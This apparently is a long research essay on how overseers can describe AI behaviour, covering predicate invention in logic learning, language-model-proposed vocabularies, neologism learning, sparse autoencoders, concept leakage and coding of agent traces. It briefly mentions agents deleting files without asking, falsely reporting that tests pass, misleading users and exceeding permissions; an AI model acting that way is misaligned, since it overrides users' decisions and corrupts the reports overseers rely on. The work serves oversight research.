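POPPI learned much faster than Popper, partly because of the experiment's settings. A rule could have at most five conditions, so Popper could not express the longer plans, whereas POPPI could by inventing predicates. Popper quickly reported that no solution existed, but Cropper and Morel recorded its time as the two-minute maximum. Metagol was the fastest until the researchers also gave it a recursive template, which made its search inefficient.

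Inventing predicates can also slow learning when a task doesn't need them. On ten programming puzzles chosen because they don't require invention, POPPI was about as accurate as Popper but usually slower. Learning to find a duplicate in a list took POPPI 91 seconds and Popper 48. POPPI was slightly faster on one puzzle, but on another it took 0.7 seconds and Popper took 0.2, which contradicts Cropper and Morel's statement that the difference was always less than double.

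Another approach invents predicates before there is any particular target to learn. Dumančić, Guns and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Relational Representations with Auto-encoding Logic Programs*, learn two programs together. The encoding program defines new predicates in terms of the old ones, and the decoding program rebuilds the original facts from the new predicates alone. The aim is to minimize

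loss = (original facts missing from the reconstruction) + (false facts in the reconstruction).

A system could reach zero loss by copying every predicate under a new name, so Dumančić and colleagues limit the average number of facts per new predicate. They report that models combining logic with probability performed better when learned from the new predicates than from the original data.

An overseer should be careful about replacing the original facts with such a compressed version. The loss weights every fact equally, so a program can rebuild nearly all of them and still omit the few about a rare event.

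### Which patterns get their own word

A learner that prefers short programs invents words for patterns it can reuse. Suppose a new predicate stands for k conditions that occur together in m places. Its definition adds k + 1 literals, and each use saves k − 1, so the program gets shorter only if

m(k − 1) > k + 1.

In POPPI's plan for 16 steps, the invented predicate stands for four steps and appears four times. Using it removes 12 literals and defining it adds 5, which reduces the total from 17 to 10. The predicate `stranded`, which stood for a full disk with nobody logged in, has only two conditions, so it would have to appear in at least four places to shorten the program. Naming a combination that appears in only one place always makes the program longer.

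This preference is awkward for oversight. The file agent's deletion without asking happened only once, but it was the event an overseer most needed to discuss.

### What invention cannot recover

Inventing a predicate cannot restore information that the feature map discarded. To prove this, let s and t be two situations with the same description, so F(s) = F(t). Let B be the background rules and D the definitions of all invented predicates.

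1. An invented predicate p is true in s exactly if it follows from F(s), B and D.
2. Since F(s) = F(t), exactly the same statements follow in t.
3. So p is true in both situations or in neither, and any explanation that uses p must treat them alike.

The proof also covers recursive definitions, definitions built on other invented predicates, and negation under the closed-world assumption. The minimum error due to the vocabulary therefore stays the same no matter how many predicates a system invents.

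In *Theory reconstruction*, Dumančić, Meert and Blockeel (2016) give each invented predicate exactly one definition in terms of the existing vocabulary, which makes its dependence on that vocabulary explicit. They also note that the language bias strongly influences which predicates a system invents.

Suppose the only word available in the delivery robot example is `marked`. It can define only four yes-or-no predicates: "marked", "not marked", "always true" and "always false". None of these separates the failures from the other encounters at unmarked crossings, so the error remains 5%. With `evening` and `marked`, 16 predicates are possible, and the error remains 1.7%.

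Invention can repair some limits of the grammar, though. Suppose another robot fails to yield only when it is late, the crossing is unmarked and it is raining, but the language allows only two conditions per rule. An invented predicate solves the problem:

```
fails_to_yield(A) :- inv(A), raining(A).
inv(A) :- late(A), unmarked(A).
```

A learner can combine any number of conditions by chaining definitions like this, as long as it may write enough rules. If each rule may have only one condition and "not" is unavailable, the learner can invent predicates only for alternatives, such as "late or unmarked", and cannot express even "late and unmarked".

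An overseer who finds clashes needs new information, unless the clashes come from randomness in the policy. If fidelity is low but there are no clashes, inventing new predicates may help.

New information can come from another measurement, such as the time left until a delivery is due, or from history. If the feature map adds facts about earlier moments, a long series of stops might distinguish a late robot from one that is on time, even if nobody recorded lateness.

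Clustering can add information too, but only if it starts from raw data. Cropper and colleagues describe CUR²LED, a system that groups similar objects and relations and turns each group into a predicate. It works on facts already in the background knowledge, so the proof applies to it. A program that groups raw camera images could pick up details that the feature map drops, but its predicates would have no definition in words, so someone would have to work out what they mean.

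### Letting a language model write the vocabulary

A language model can go back to the raw records and propose predicates that nobody declared. In *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, Yang, Wu and Yue (2026) use one to write the whole language bias, which consists of predicates, types and limits on rule size. One copy of the model, the "actor", proposes these after reading a few example texts. A "critic" checks for missing or redundant concepts, while ordinary code checks the syntax. After at most five rounds, a "translator" reads all the texts and turns them into facts. An ILP system then searches for rules that minimize program size plus errors.

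Yang and colleagues tested this on two artificial tasks. SHOES asks whether a pair of shoes is suitable for business, and ZENDO asks whether an arrangement of pieces follows a hidden rule, which may involve how the pieces relate to each other. They compared the pipeline with two methods in which language models write the hypotheses directly, either as code (Iterative Hypothesis Refinement) or in plain language (HypoGeniC). The ranges show accuracy across language models:

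| Method | SHOES | ZENDO |
|---|---|---|
| Automated language bias with ILP | 87.9–88.3% | 76.7–81.3% |
| Iterative Hypothesis Refinement | 95.0–98.3% | 46.7–60.0% |
| HypoGeniC | 51.7–83.3% | 46.7–73.3% |

The pipeline did clearly better on ZENDO and gave similar results with all four language models. On SHOES, it did worse than the method that writes code.

These results give little evidence about whether the model can find a missing word. The researchers generated the texts from templates that name every relevant attribute, such as color, material and price, so the actor mostly had to copy words. They also didn't include an expert-written vocabulary as a baseline. And if a log has no record that a robot was late, rereading it will not reveal the delay.

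*ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for patterns that no text states. It disguised nine types of poker hand by presenting the cards as train cars, the suits as shapes and the ranks as load numbers. When asked what the data showed, the model identified a well-known puzzle about trains. When the labels were neutral, such as X₁ and X₂, it recognized poker immediately.

The initial vocabulary had three predicates, which link a train to its cars and give each car's shape and load. ADVENT works as follows:

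1. A quick search checks whether the existing predicates can express any general pattern.
2. If they can't, a language model sees five positive and two negative examples and proposes new predicates with names and definitions.
3. Prolog runs each definition on examples and shows the model the results, with positive and negative examples listed separately.
4. The model revises its proposals, for at most three rounds.
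5. Aleph learns a rule using the old and new predicates.

Successful predicates go into a pool for later tasks. A run counted as a success only if it produced the correct rule. The percentages below are averages over seven language models, with five runs per concept.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone, cards in any order | 0 of 9 concepts |
| Aleph alone, cards in five fixed positions | 6 of 9 concepts |
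| Language model, no checking | 58% |
| Language model criticizes its own predicates | 73% |
| Prolog checks (ADVENT) | 80% |
| Prolog checks, no pool | 67% |

The rise from 0% to 58% came mostly from adding basic operations rather than new terms for describing cards. The original facts already contain every card's rank and suit. Aleph couldn't learn what a pair is because it had no way to express that two cards are different, so a single card could be matched with itself. The language model added an inequality, and for straights it added arithmetic. A user could have declared the inequality in one line, so a fairer baseline would give Aleph the same basic operations.

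Yu and colleagues kept all the necessary facts. If they had removed the suits, no predicate defined from the remaining facts could have identified a flush.

### Does the model bring its own blind spots?

A language model may replace a human expert's omissions with its own. Some evidence suggests that models have distinct habits of description. *ALBI*, which uses a language model to propose rules but not yet to invent predicates, solved all 30 of its test tasks with each of three models. The models also used operations that nobody had declared, so the same declared vocabulary led to different explanation languages in practice. GPT 5.4 Pro used Prolog's built-in notation for splitting a list in nine of ten list-processing tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro in one, and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

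The models also relied on the meanings of names. When the researchers replaced meaningful predicate names with labels such as p₁, all three models still solved every task but needed 1.36 to 1.67 times as many attempts. Their success is reassuring about their ability to reason without familiar words. However, Popper had solved all 30 tasks using only the declared predicates, so the experiment couldn't show what a model does when a predicate it needs is missing.

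An overseer can delete a predicate from a declaration and repeat the search, but a language model may bring back an equivalent operation without declaring it. The experiment would be informative only if someone rejected every rule that uses an undeclared operation.

Testing a predicate on examples catches some of a model's mistakes. In one of ADVENT's runs on pairs, the model first proposed that the cards share a suit. Prolog showed that this was also true of negative examples, and the model switched to matching ranks. When the model had to criticize its own proposals instead, it relied increasingly on superficial features and never found the pattern.

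But tests don't reveal a proxy that fits all the examples, or a concept that the model never proposes. The second problem arose when a model defined a straight as five different ranks with the highest exactly four above the lowest. The data records an ace as 1, so this definition misses the straight from ten to ace. Aleph found the exception and added a second rule, which it could do only because the original predicates were still available. Overseers who accept new predicates from a language model should therefore keep the original ones.

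None of these studies measures whether different language models overlook the same things. To find out, researchers could plant known causes in an agent's behavior, give several models the same raw logs, and record which causes each model's vocabulary can express. If the models miss the same causes, asking a second model would provide little protection. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls it an unresolved challenge for a system to invent concepts that its designers did not specify.

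### Names that suggest too much

Most ILP systems give invented predicates names like `inv1`, so people have to work out what the predicates mean. In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used seven language models to suggest better names. Each model generated three suggestions per predicate and then selected the best one. Four of the models scored the names, giving 1 for a precise name, 0.5 for one that was correct but too general, and 0 for a wrong one. Fourteen people scored most of the names on the same scale.

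The models named familiar relations fairly easily. Six of the seven recognized "parent" in the rule for grandparents, and the two best, GPT-4o and o3-mini (both well behind current models), named every predicate in a larger set of family rules. But for 24 predicates from a real chemistry dataset, Gentili and colleagues could not tell without an expert whether the suggested names were meaningful, and they describe the attempt as unsuccessful.

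The judges' mistakes are more worrying for oversight than the missing names. For a predicate meaning that one number divides another, the language models preferred "divisible", which reverses the relation. The human judges chose correctly there, but 8 of the 14 gave at least partial credit to "ancestor" as a name for the parent relation. Every parent is an ancestor, so the name sounds reasonable, but a reader would wrongly think the relation includes great-grandparents.

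A name can also imply something that the predicate's definition doesn't support. In one example, Popper invented a predicate that is true if a road or a one-way street leads from one place to another. Two language models named it `is_connected`, and the judges scored that name as highly as `direct_connection`. Yet many readers would assume that if A is connected to B, then B is connected to A, which is false for a one-way street.

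Suppose a system defines a predicate for the delivery robot as "evening and unmarked", and a language model names it `rushed`. The explanation "the robot fails to yield when rushed" would sound like a discovery about lateness, although the facts contain only the time of day and the type of crossing. Prolog can check the definition against examples, but it can't check whether the English name fits the definition.

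Target names can mislead in the same way. Yu and colleagues report the rule `one_pair(A) :- has_duplicate_rank(A)`. It fits their data because the negative examples for this concept are hands with no pair. But the rule is also true of a full house, which does not count as one pair in poker.

An overseer could test a name by showing people only the name, asking them to classify some cases, and comparing their answers with the definition. For `one_pair`, including a single full house would reveal the mismatch between name and definition. Showing the definition next to the name takes less work, but readers may stop checking the definition once the name seems clear.

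### Do invented predicates help readers?

A shorter program isn't necessarily easier to understand. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested this in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They built on a 2017 paper by Schmid and others, which defined a program's comprehensibility as how accurately people in trials could apply it to new cases after studying it briefly.

In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students who knew some Prolog saw programs for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The programs called each of these relations `p`. Each student saw two programs with an invented predicate for "parent", called `p1`, and two without. Some students saw the familiar words `mother` and `father`, while others saw `q1` and `q2`. Everyone tried to name each relation, either before or after answering seven questions about the program.

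Familiar words made the programs easier to understand, but the invented predicate did not help in general. Its best case was great-grandparent, where it reduces eight rules to three and 32 literals to 8. Even there, it raised scores only among students who saw `q1` and `q2` and named the relation after answering the questions. The estimated gain was about 1.6 points out of 7, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.09).

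Whether students recognized the relation made a clearer difference:

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Average score if correct | Average score if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

This doesn't show that finding a name causes understanding. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that students who were better at answering the questions may simply have been better at recognizing the relation. Asking students to think of a name first did not improve their answers.

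The second experiment disguised the grandparent relation as fictional chemistry. The researchers asked 22 students to work out the rule from examples. Only 13 tried to write it down, and one succeeded. The other 21 answered an average of 1.76 questions out of 7 correctly before seeing Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. That is good evidence that machine-learned rules can teach people something they would not find alone. But the students saw the relation written as four rules, without an invented predicate, so the improvement is not evidence that inventing predicates helps.

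Both experiments tested whether people could apply a program whose rules were correct. An overseer also needs a different skill, which is noticing when an invented word hides a distinction. Students who gave a wrong name often took longer to think of it, so Muggleton and colleagues suggest that a system could show examples of a predicate when a reader is slow to name it. This might help overseers too, and the most useful examples for them would be cases where the name a reader is likely to choose doesn't fit the definition.

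## Are existing human words enough to describe a neural network?

Unlike the predicates that ILP systems invent, a trained network's own categories come without definitions that a reader can look up, and some may match no human word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people therefore need new words to understand AI. Kambhampati and colleagues argue instead that AI systems must communicate in symbols people understand, whatever they use internally, because people can't get by without symbols.

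Explainers that take their list of concepts from users follow the second view. The two sides partly agree, since Kambhampati and colleagues also expect people to learn some concepts from machines. In practice, they differ most on what to do when a familiar word almost fits.

### The case for new words

OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new label, such as sentiment with a small M for "machine". The new label would remind readers that the network's category probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

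They also think that people arrive at the right level of detail because they need words to be useful. People would almost never use a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys little. A new word like "doomscroll" stays in use because it falls between these extremes.

Some people expect the gap between human and machine concepts to close as models improve, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems with superhuman abilities are more likely to widen it. They also respond to people who want a complete map of a network's features and circuits, or an exact account with no abstraction. They argue that such maps don't scale to large models, and that even a full wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system hasn't explained how the worm behaves.

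The remaining objection is that existing words are enough if we allow longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues agree that a long description may be possible for any concept, but say it would be cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to repeat its description every time and couldn't form "houseboat". This makes new words useful but not necessary, in the terms Cropper and Morel use for invented predicates.

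Other evidence suggests that the gap is smaller than one might expect. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's internal activity.

### Teaching a model a new word

A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues teach a model a new word in three steps:

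1. Add the word to the model's vocabulary with a starting embedding.
2. Write requests that use the word, and pair each with one response that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, until the model favors the fitting responses.

Because the rest of the model stays frozen, it behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word.

In one experiment, researchers asked Gemma, a small Google model, to "ensure" that its answers had 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. None of its answers to the test questions did. When a trained word replaced "ensure", many more answers had the right length.

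Another experiment trained a new word for variety. Gemma had to find a secret number from 1 to 9 by guessing repeatedly. Random guessing succeeds within ten tries 69% of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of success was only about 20% even after 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied and greatly improved its chances.

These results are evidence of better control, but they don't show that people lacked a word for something inside the network, because people already have words for length and variety. A third experiment comes closer to showing that. Gemma scored its own answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers trained a new word for the answers it scored highly. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma produced answers with an average score of 3.8, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good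 ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds, which fits the researchers' finding that it often gave refusals its lowest scores.

Later work suggests that a new word mostly activates what a model already knows. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained one word on an article about the Eiffel Tower and another on an article about a fictional tower in Montevideo. The model answered factual questions accurately with the first word, but with the second it identified the topic as a landmark in Montevideo and often made up names, dates and heights.

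*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) found that new words outperformed a common fine-tuning method when both used the same data and settings, though identical settings may have favored one method. Researchers have also begun to use new words in alignment training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word for a worrying trait, uses that word as the entire system prompt while "inoculating" the model against the trait, and removes the word before deployment.

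### Asking the model what the word means

A new word helps an overseer only if someone can find out what it means. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven concepts, then asked the model to suggest synonyms and answer a questionnaire about each word. A stronger model condensed the questionnaire answers into a description. To check a synonym or description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

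The table shows how far each version moved the model from its ordinary behavior (0%) to that of the training examples (100%):

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
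| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Long descriptions in ordinary English did almost as well as the new words, which supports the view that existing words are enough. But the researchers began with concepts they could already describe in English, so at least one description was likely to work. A fairer test would use a concept that nobody could describe beforehand.

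Single words did much worse, and some worked for no obvious reason. For example, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for the neologism that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The effect was even stronger in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different model, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". An overseer who saw "lack" in an explanation would recognize the word but probably misunderstand it. Park and colleagues found that models sometimes invent new words when asked about a neologism.

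A description can also pass the test without being accurate. The description for wrong answers told the model to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with a random word or string of characters. The resulting answers scored as even more wrong than the training examples, but replying with random characters is different from giving an incorrect answer. The test compares only the scores, so it doesn't detect the difference. This is another instance of the proxy problem, and reading the two sets of answers side by side would reveal it.

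People can also use a new word without understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. They could train and use the word without knowing what makes an answer probable to Gemini. Requests with this word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained examples instead.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

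The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human players don't seem to use, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters who were current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

Before AlphaZero moves, it explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with clearly worse ones. They represented a concept as a list of numbers v, chosen so that most of its entries are zero and so that, at every step,

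v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻.

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal activity along the better and worse continuations, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The concept is therefore at least as strongly present throughout the plan AlphaZero chose as in the plans it rejected. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)

Most of these concepts were of little use. The researchers tested each one by teaching it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in the relevant positions, and this eliminated 97.6% of them. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from human games could represent those concepts as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

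That novelty test analyzes human games through AlphaZero's network, so it measures only what people play, which may differ from what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea well but almost never use it.

Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

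| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, or 11 puzzles in total. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small. If each concept's score changed by a whole number of puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still encouraging but much less certain.

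The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less likely with top players. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they controlled for general learning by training another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar comparison with grandmasters would help a lot.

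One concept involves quiet moves that prepare a sacrifice much later. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square that the grandmaster had chosen immediately. This seemingly pointless detour lets White later give up the queen and still be better, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

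An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes a less successful case. A player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new puzzle for the same concept. The paper also notes that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, so their scores may understate what they learned.

The grandmasters saw no names or descriptions of the concepts, so the study doesn't settle whether they needed new words. It shows that experts can probably learn some machine concepts from examples alone. An overseer usually has to explain a problem to other people as well, and the researchers found these concepts hard to describe in words without oversimplifying them. Even after the lessons, some of the world's best players failed to predict AlphaZero's move in more than half of the puzzles.

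### A dictionary learned from the network

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) extract a whole vocabulary from a network at once. When a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A single number may be high for several unrelated topics, so reading them one by one reveals little. An SAE instead rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the procedure:

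1. An encoder turns the activations x into a strength for every feature, f = σ(W₁x + b₁), where σ makes sure that most strengths are zero.
2. A decoder adds up the active features in proportion to their strengths, which gives an approximate copy of the activations, x̂ = W₂f + b₂.
3. Training adjusts the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f). The first part is the copying error, and the second is a penalty that grows as more features are active.
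4. A person or language model reads texts that activate a feature and gives it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

As with minimum description length, training balances two quantities, here the number of active features and the copying error. No human words are involved until step 4, but the features still depend on several choices that people make before training, so they are not purely the network's own vocabulary.

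*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proves that common sparse autoencoder (SAE) designs make different assumptions about how a network stores concepts. In the ReLU and JumpReLU designs, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all others. The TopK design activates the same number of features for every input, even though some concepts are more complex than others.

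Tests on artificial data with known answers confirmed this. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1 for a concept that a flat boundary could isolate, but at most 0.5 for one that no flat boundary could. In another test, five concepts each varied along 6 to 126 independent directions. TopK captured 80% of a concept's variation only if it could use more features than the concept had directions.

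Hindupur and colleagues then built SpaDE, which compares activations with learned reference points. It scored 1 for both concepts in the first test. But SpaDE also assumes that distance separates concepts, and its inventors don't claim it is best for every purpose. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) adds that most SAEs treat a concept as a direction, and that this assumption determines what counts as finding a concept. For example, days of the week seem to form a circle inside some language models, which no single direction can represent.

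The size of a feature dictionary affects which concepts get their own feature. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square", while a dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination, including "blue square". Both are perfectly accurate, but the sparsity penalty favors the larger one because it needs only one active feature instead of two. An overseer searching the larger dictionary for "blue" would find three separate features, one for each blue shape.

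Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 Small and found both combined and entirely new features. When they doubled the dictionary from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the larger dictionary's features had no close match in the smaller one. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure".

Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE to break down the features of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into simpler ones for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. These breakdowns are rough, since they explained only 55% of the variation among the original features. The researchers conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and they recommend trying several sizes.

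Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed between runs. Two runs on the language model Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. Two runs on a much smaller model, with dictionaries of about 33,000 features, shared 42%. Across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in no other.

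Many of the unshared features are interpretable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in another run responds to letters inside longer words. An overseer with only the dictionary from that other run would lack a feature for those citations and see no sign that one was missing.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the study used smaller dictionaries and a less strict test for a match.

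Most features reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. These unstable features tended to respond to details such as punctuation or parts of words, and removing the features had little effect on the model's predictions. Together, they covered much the same region of the network's activity in every run but divided it differently each time. Studying them as a group would therefore be safer than relying on the label of any single one.

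I would still be careful about ignoring the unstable features in oversight, because the small effect is an average over ordinary text, and each of these features is active on only about 0.18% of words. A rare but dangerous behavior might have just as little effect on the average.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

Concept bottleneck models avoid the labeling problem because people name the concepts before training. The model has to reach its answer through those concepts, so the answer should depend only on them. In practice, other information often gets through, which researchers call leakage.

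*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a model that must decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even but has concepts for only two of the ten digits, say, 4 and 5. If the model gives only a yes-or-no answer for each concept, it can recognize a 4 or a 5 but has to guess for the other eight digits. If all digits are equally common, its best possible accuracy is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

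Most bottleneck models pass on probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. An image of a 9 might get 0.03 for "is a 4" because the two digits look similar, while a 0 gets 0.001. Both mean "no" to a reader, but the next part of the model can use the difference to exceed 60% accuracy. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that probabilities carry extra information even for concepts unrelated to the task, and that this leakage grows as more random concepts are added.

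*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

leakage = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c),

where y is the correct answer, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the probabilities, and H the remaining uncertainty. In the digit example, the yes-or-no concepts leave 0.8 bits of uncertainty, because eight of the ten digits still require a coin flip. If the probabilities reduced this to 0.3 bits, the leakage would be 0.5 bits.

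Leakage could mislead someone overseeing the delivery robot. Suppose a bottleneck model predicts the robot's behavior using only the concept "unmarked". At unmarked crossings, it might assign that concept a probability of 0.99 when the robot is late and 0.95 when it is on time. The model could use this difference to predict every failure to yield, but the overseer would see "unmarked: yes" in both cases. The high accuracy would suggest that the vocabulary is complete, even though it lacks "late".

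An overseer can check for leakage by rounding every probability to yes or no and retraining the part that predicts the answer. In the robot's case, accuracy would drop to 95%, the most that "unmarked" alone allows. A drop doesn't prove leakage, though, because rounding also removes legitimate doubt about unclear cases. Checking the concepts' accuracy isn't enough either, since *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that even accurate concepts can leak.

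*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) points out that leakage disappears if a model learns its concepts separately from the task and passes on only yes-or-no values. But an incomplete list of concepts then limits accuracy. This can help oversight, because the errors show that concepts are missing.

### How far does the comparison with ILP hold?

An SAE's design, size and penalty act like a language bias, since they determine before training starts which dictionaries are possible. An ILP user can check a list of declarations and see that it has no predicate for speed, but nobody can tell from an SAE's settings which concepts they exclude. Hindupur and colleagues needed a mathematical analysis and several experiments to find what kinds of concepts a ReLU SAE misses.

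Testing the effect of a single word is also harder with an SAE than in ILP, where a user can delete one predicate and keep the others. Retraining an SAE with a different size may replace "blue" and "square" with "blue square", so the other words change too. The closest equivalent to deleting one predicate is to train several dictionaries with different designs, sizes and seeds, and check whether a conclusion holds in all of them.

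An SAE has the clear advantage of working directly from the network's activations. Inventing predicates can't recover facts that a feature map dropped, but if the delivery robot's network represents lateness, an SAE might find a feature for it even though nobody recorded lateness in the traces. Someone would still have to recognize the feature and check its label against real deadlines. A plausible label is weak evidence by itself, because even features from untrained networks received plausible explanations in work that Gerasimov and colleagues cite.

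The dictionary also has no grammar, so it may show that features for lateness and unmarked crossings are both active, but not whether the robot fails to yield because of one, the other or the combination. To find out, an overseer would have to change the features and observe the robot's actions, or learn rules that use the features as predicates.

When a dictionary lacks a feature, its copying error can rise on inputs where that feature would be active. A smaller GPT-2 dictionary without a "make sure" feature had a copying error of 3.29 when that feature was active in a larger dictionary, compared with 2.70 at other times. The larger dictionary's error rose only half as much. To find missing features, overseers could look for inputs that a dictionary copies unusually badly and examine what they have in common.

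## What do fixed lists of behaviors miss when language-model agents are reviewed?

A language-model agent leaves a record in ordinary words, including its written reasoning, its commands and their results. Anyone can read this record without decoding a network, but an agent may work for hours, and nobody can read every trace of a widely used one. Reviewers therefore often reduce traces to counts of named behaviors, which social scientists call coding. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, describe a program that codes traces with a list called Act·ONOMY:

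1. Split the trace into turns, each with an observation, a thought and an action.
2. Pick out passages in the thoughts and actions that indicate a behavior.
3. Give each passage a label from the list, or propose a more detailed label if none fits.
4. Settle ambiguous passages with a library of earlier decisions made by people.
5. Count the labels and summarize what the agent did.

A fixed list of behaviors is an explanation language. Its labels are the vocabulary, and its grammar is usually just counting how often each label occurs, which ignores order. An agent that tests its code and then submits it gets the same counts as one that submits first and tests afterwards.

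The labels can also hide differences between actions. Act·ONOMY has a label for telling the user the outcome of a task. An agent that reports "all tests pass" gets this label whether or not the tests passed, and because the label fits, nothing prompts the program to propose a new one.

### A list built from research papers

Gao and colleagues started with 35 research papers on AI agents, from which a language model extracted sentences describing what the agents do. They set aside seven papers for testing and dropped eight off-topic papers, which left 565 sentences from 20 papers. The model suggested a label for each sentence, and six of the researchers accepted, renamed or rejected the suggestions. The final list has 10 actions (such as planning, retrieval and reflecting), 46 sub-actions and 120 detailed categories.

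The seven remaining papers produced no new actions and only minor variations of sub-actions. In a larger test with 3,455 sentences from 211 papers, the two upper levels stayed fairly stable, but new behaviors kept appearing at the most detailed level. The stability of the upper levels is only limited reassurance, because almost any behavior fits under an action as broad as "executing".

The list is also drawn entirely from sentences in papers. Gao and colleagues warn that it may under-represent silent, low-level behaviors that only traces reveal, because researchers tend to write about what they designed their agents to do. None of the 46 sub-actions covers misleading a user, exceeding permissions or getting stuck in a loop.

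The closest Gao and colleagues come to comparing Act·ONOMY with a list built from traces involves SWE-agent, a system that repairs software. Its developers had grouped its frequent command sequences into five categories: reproducing a bug, finding the file, finding the line, editing and submitting. Act·ONOMY also identified planning, evaluating, deciding, reflecting and the use of memory. This is evidence that Act·ONOMY captures behaviors the five categories miss. Gao and colleagues also warn about what Act·ONOMY itself leaves out, but they don't report a test of that.

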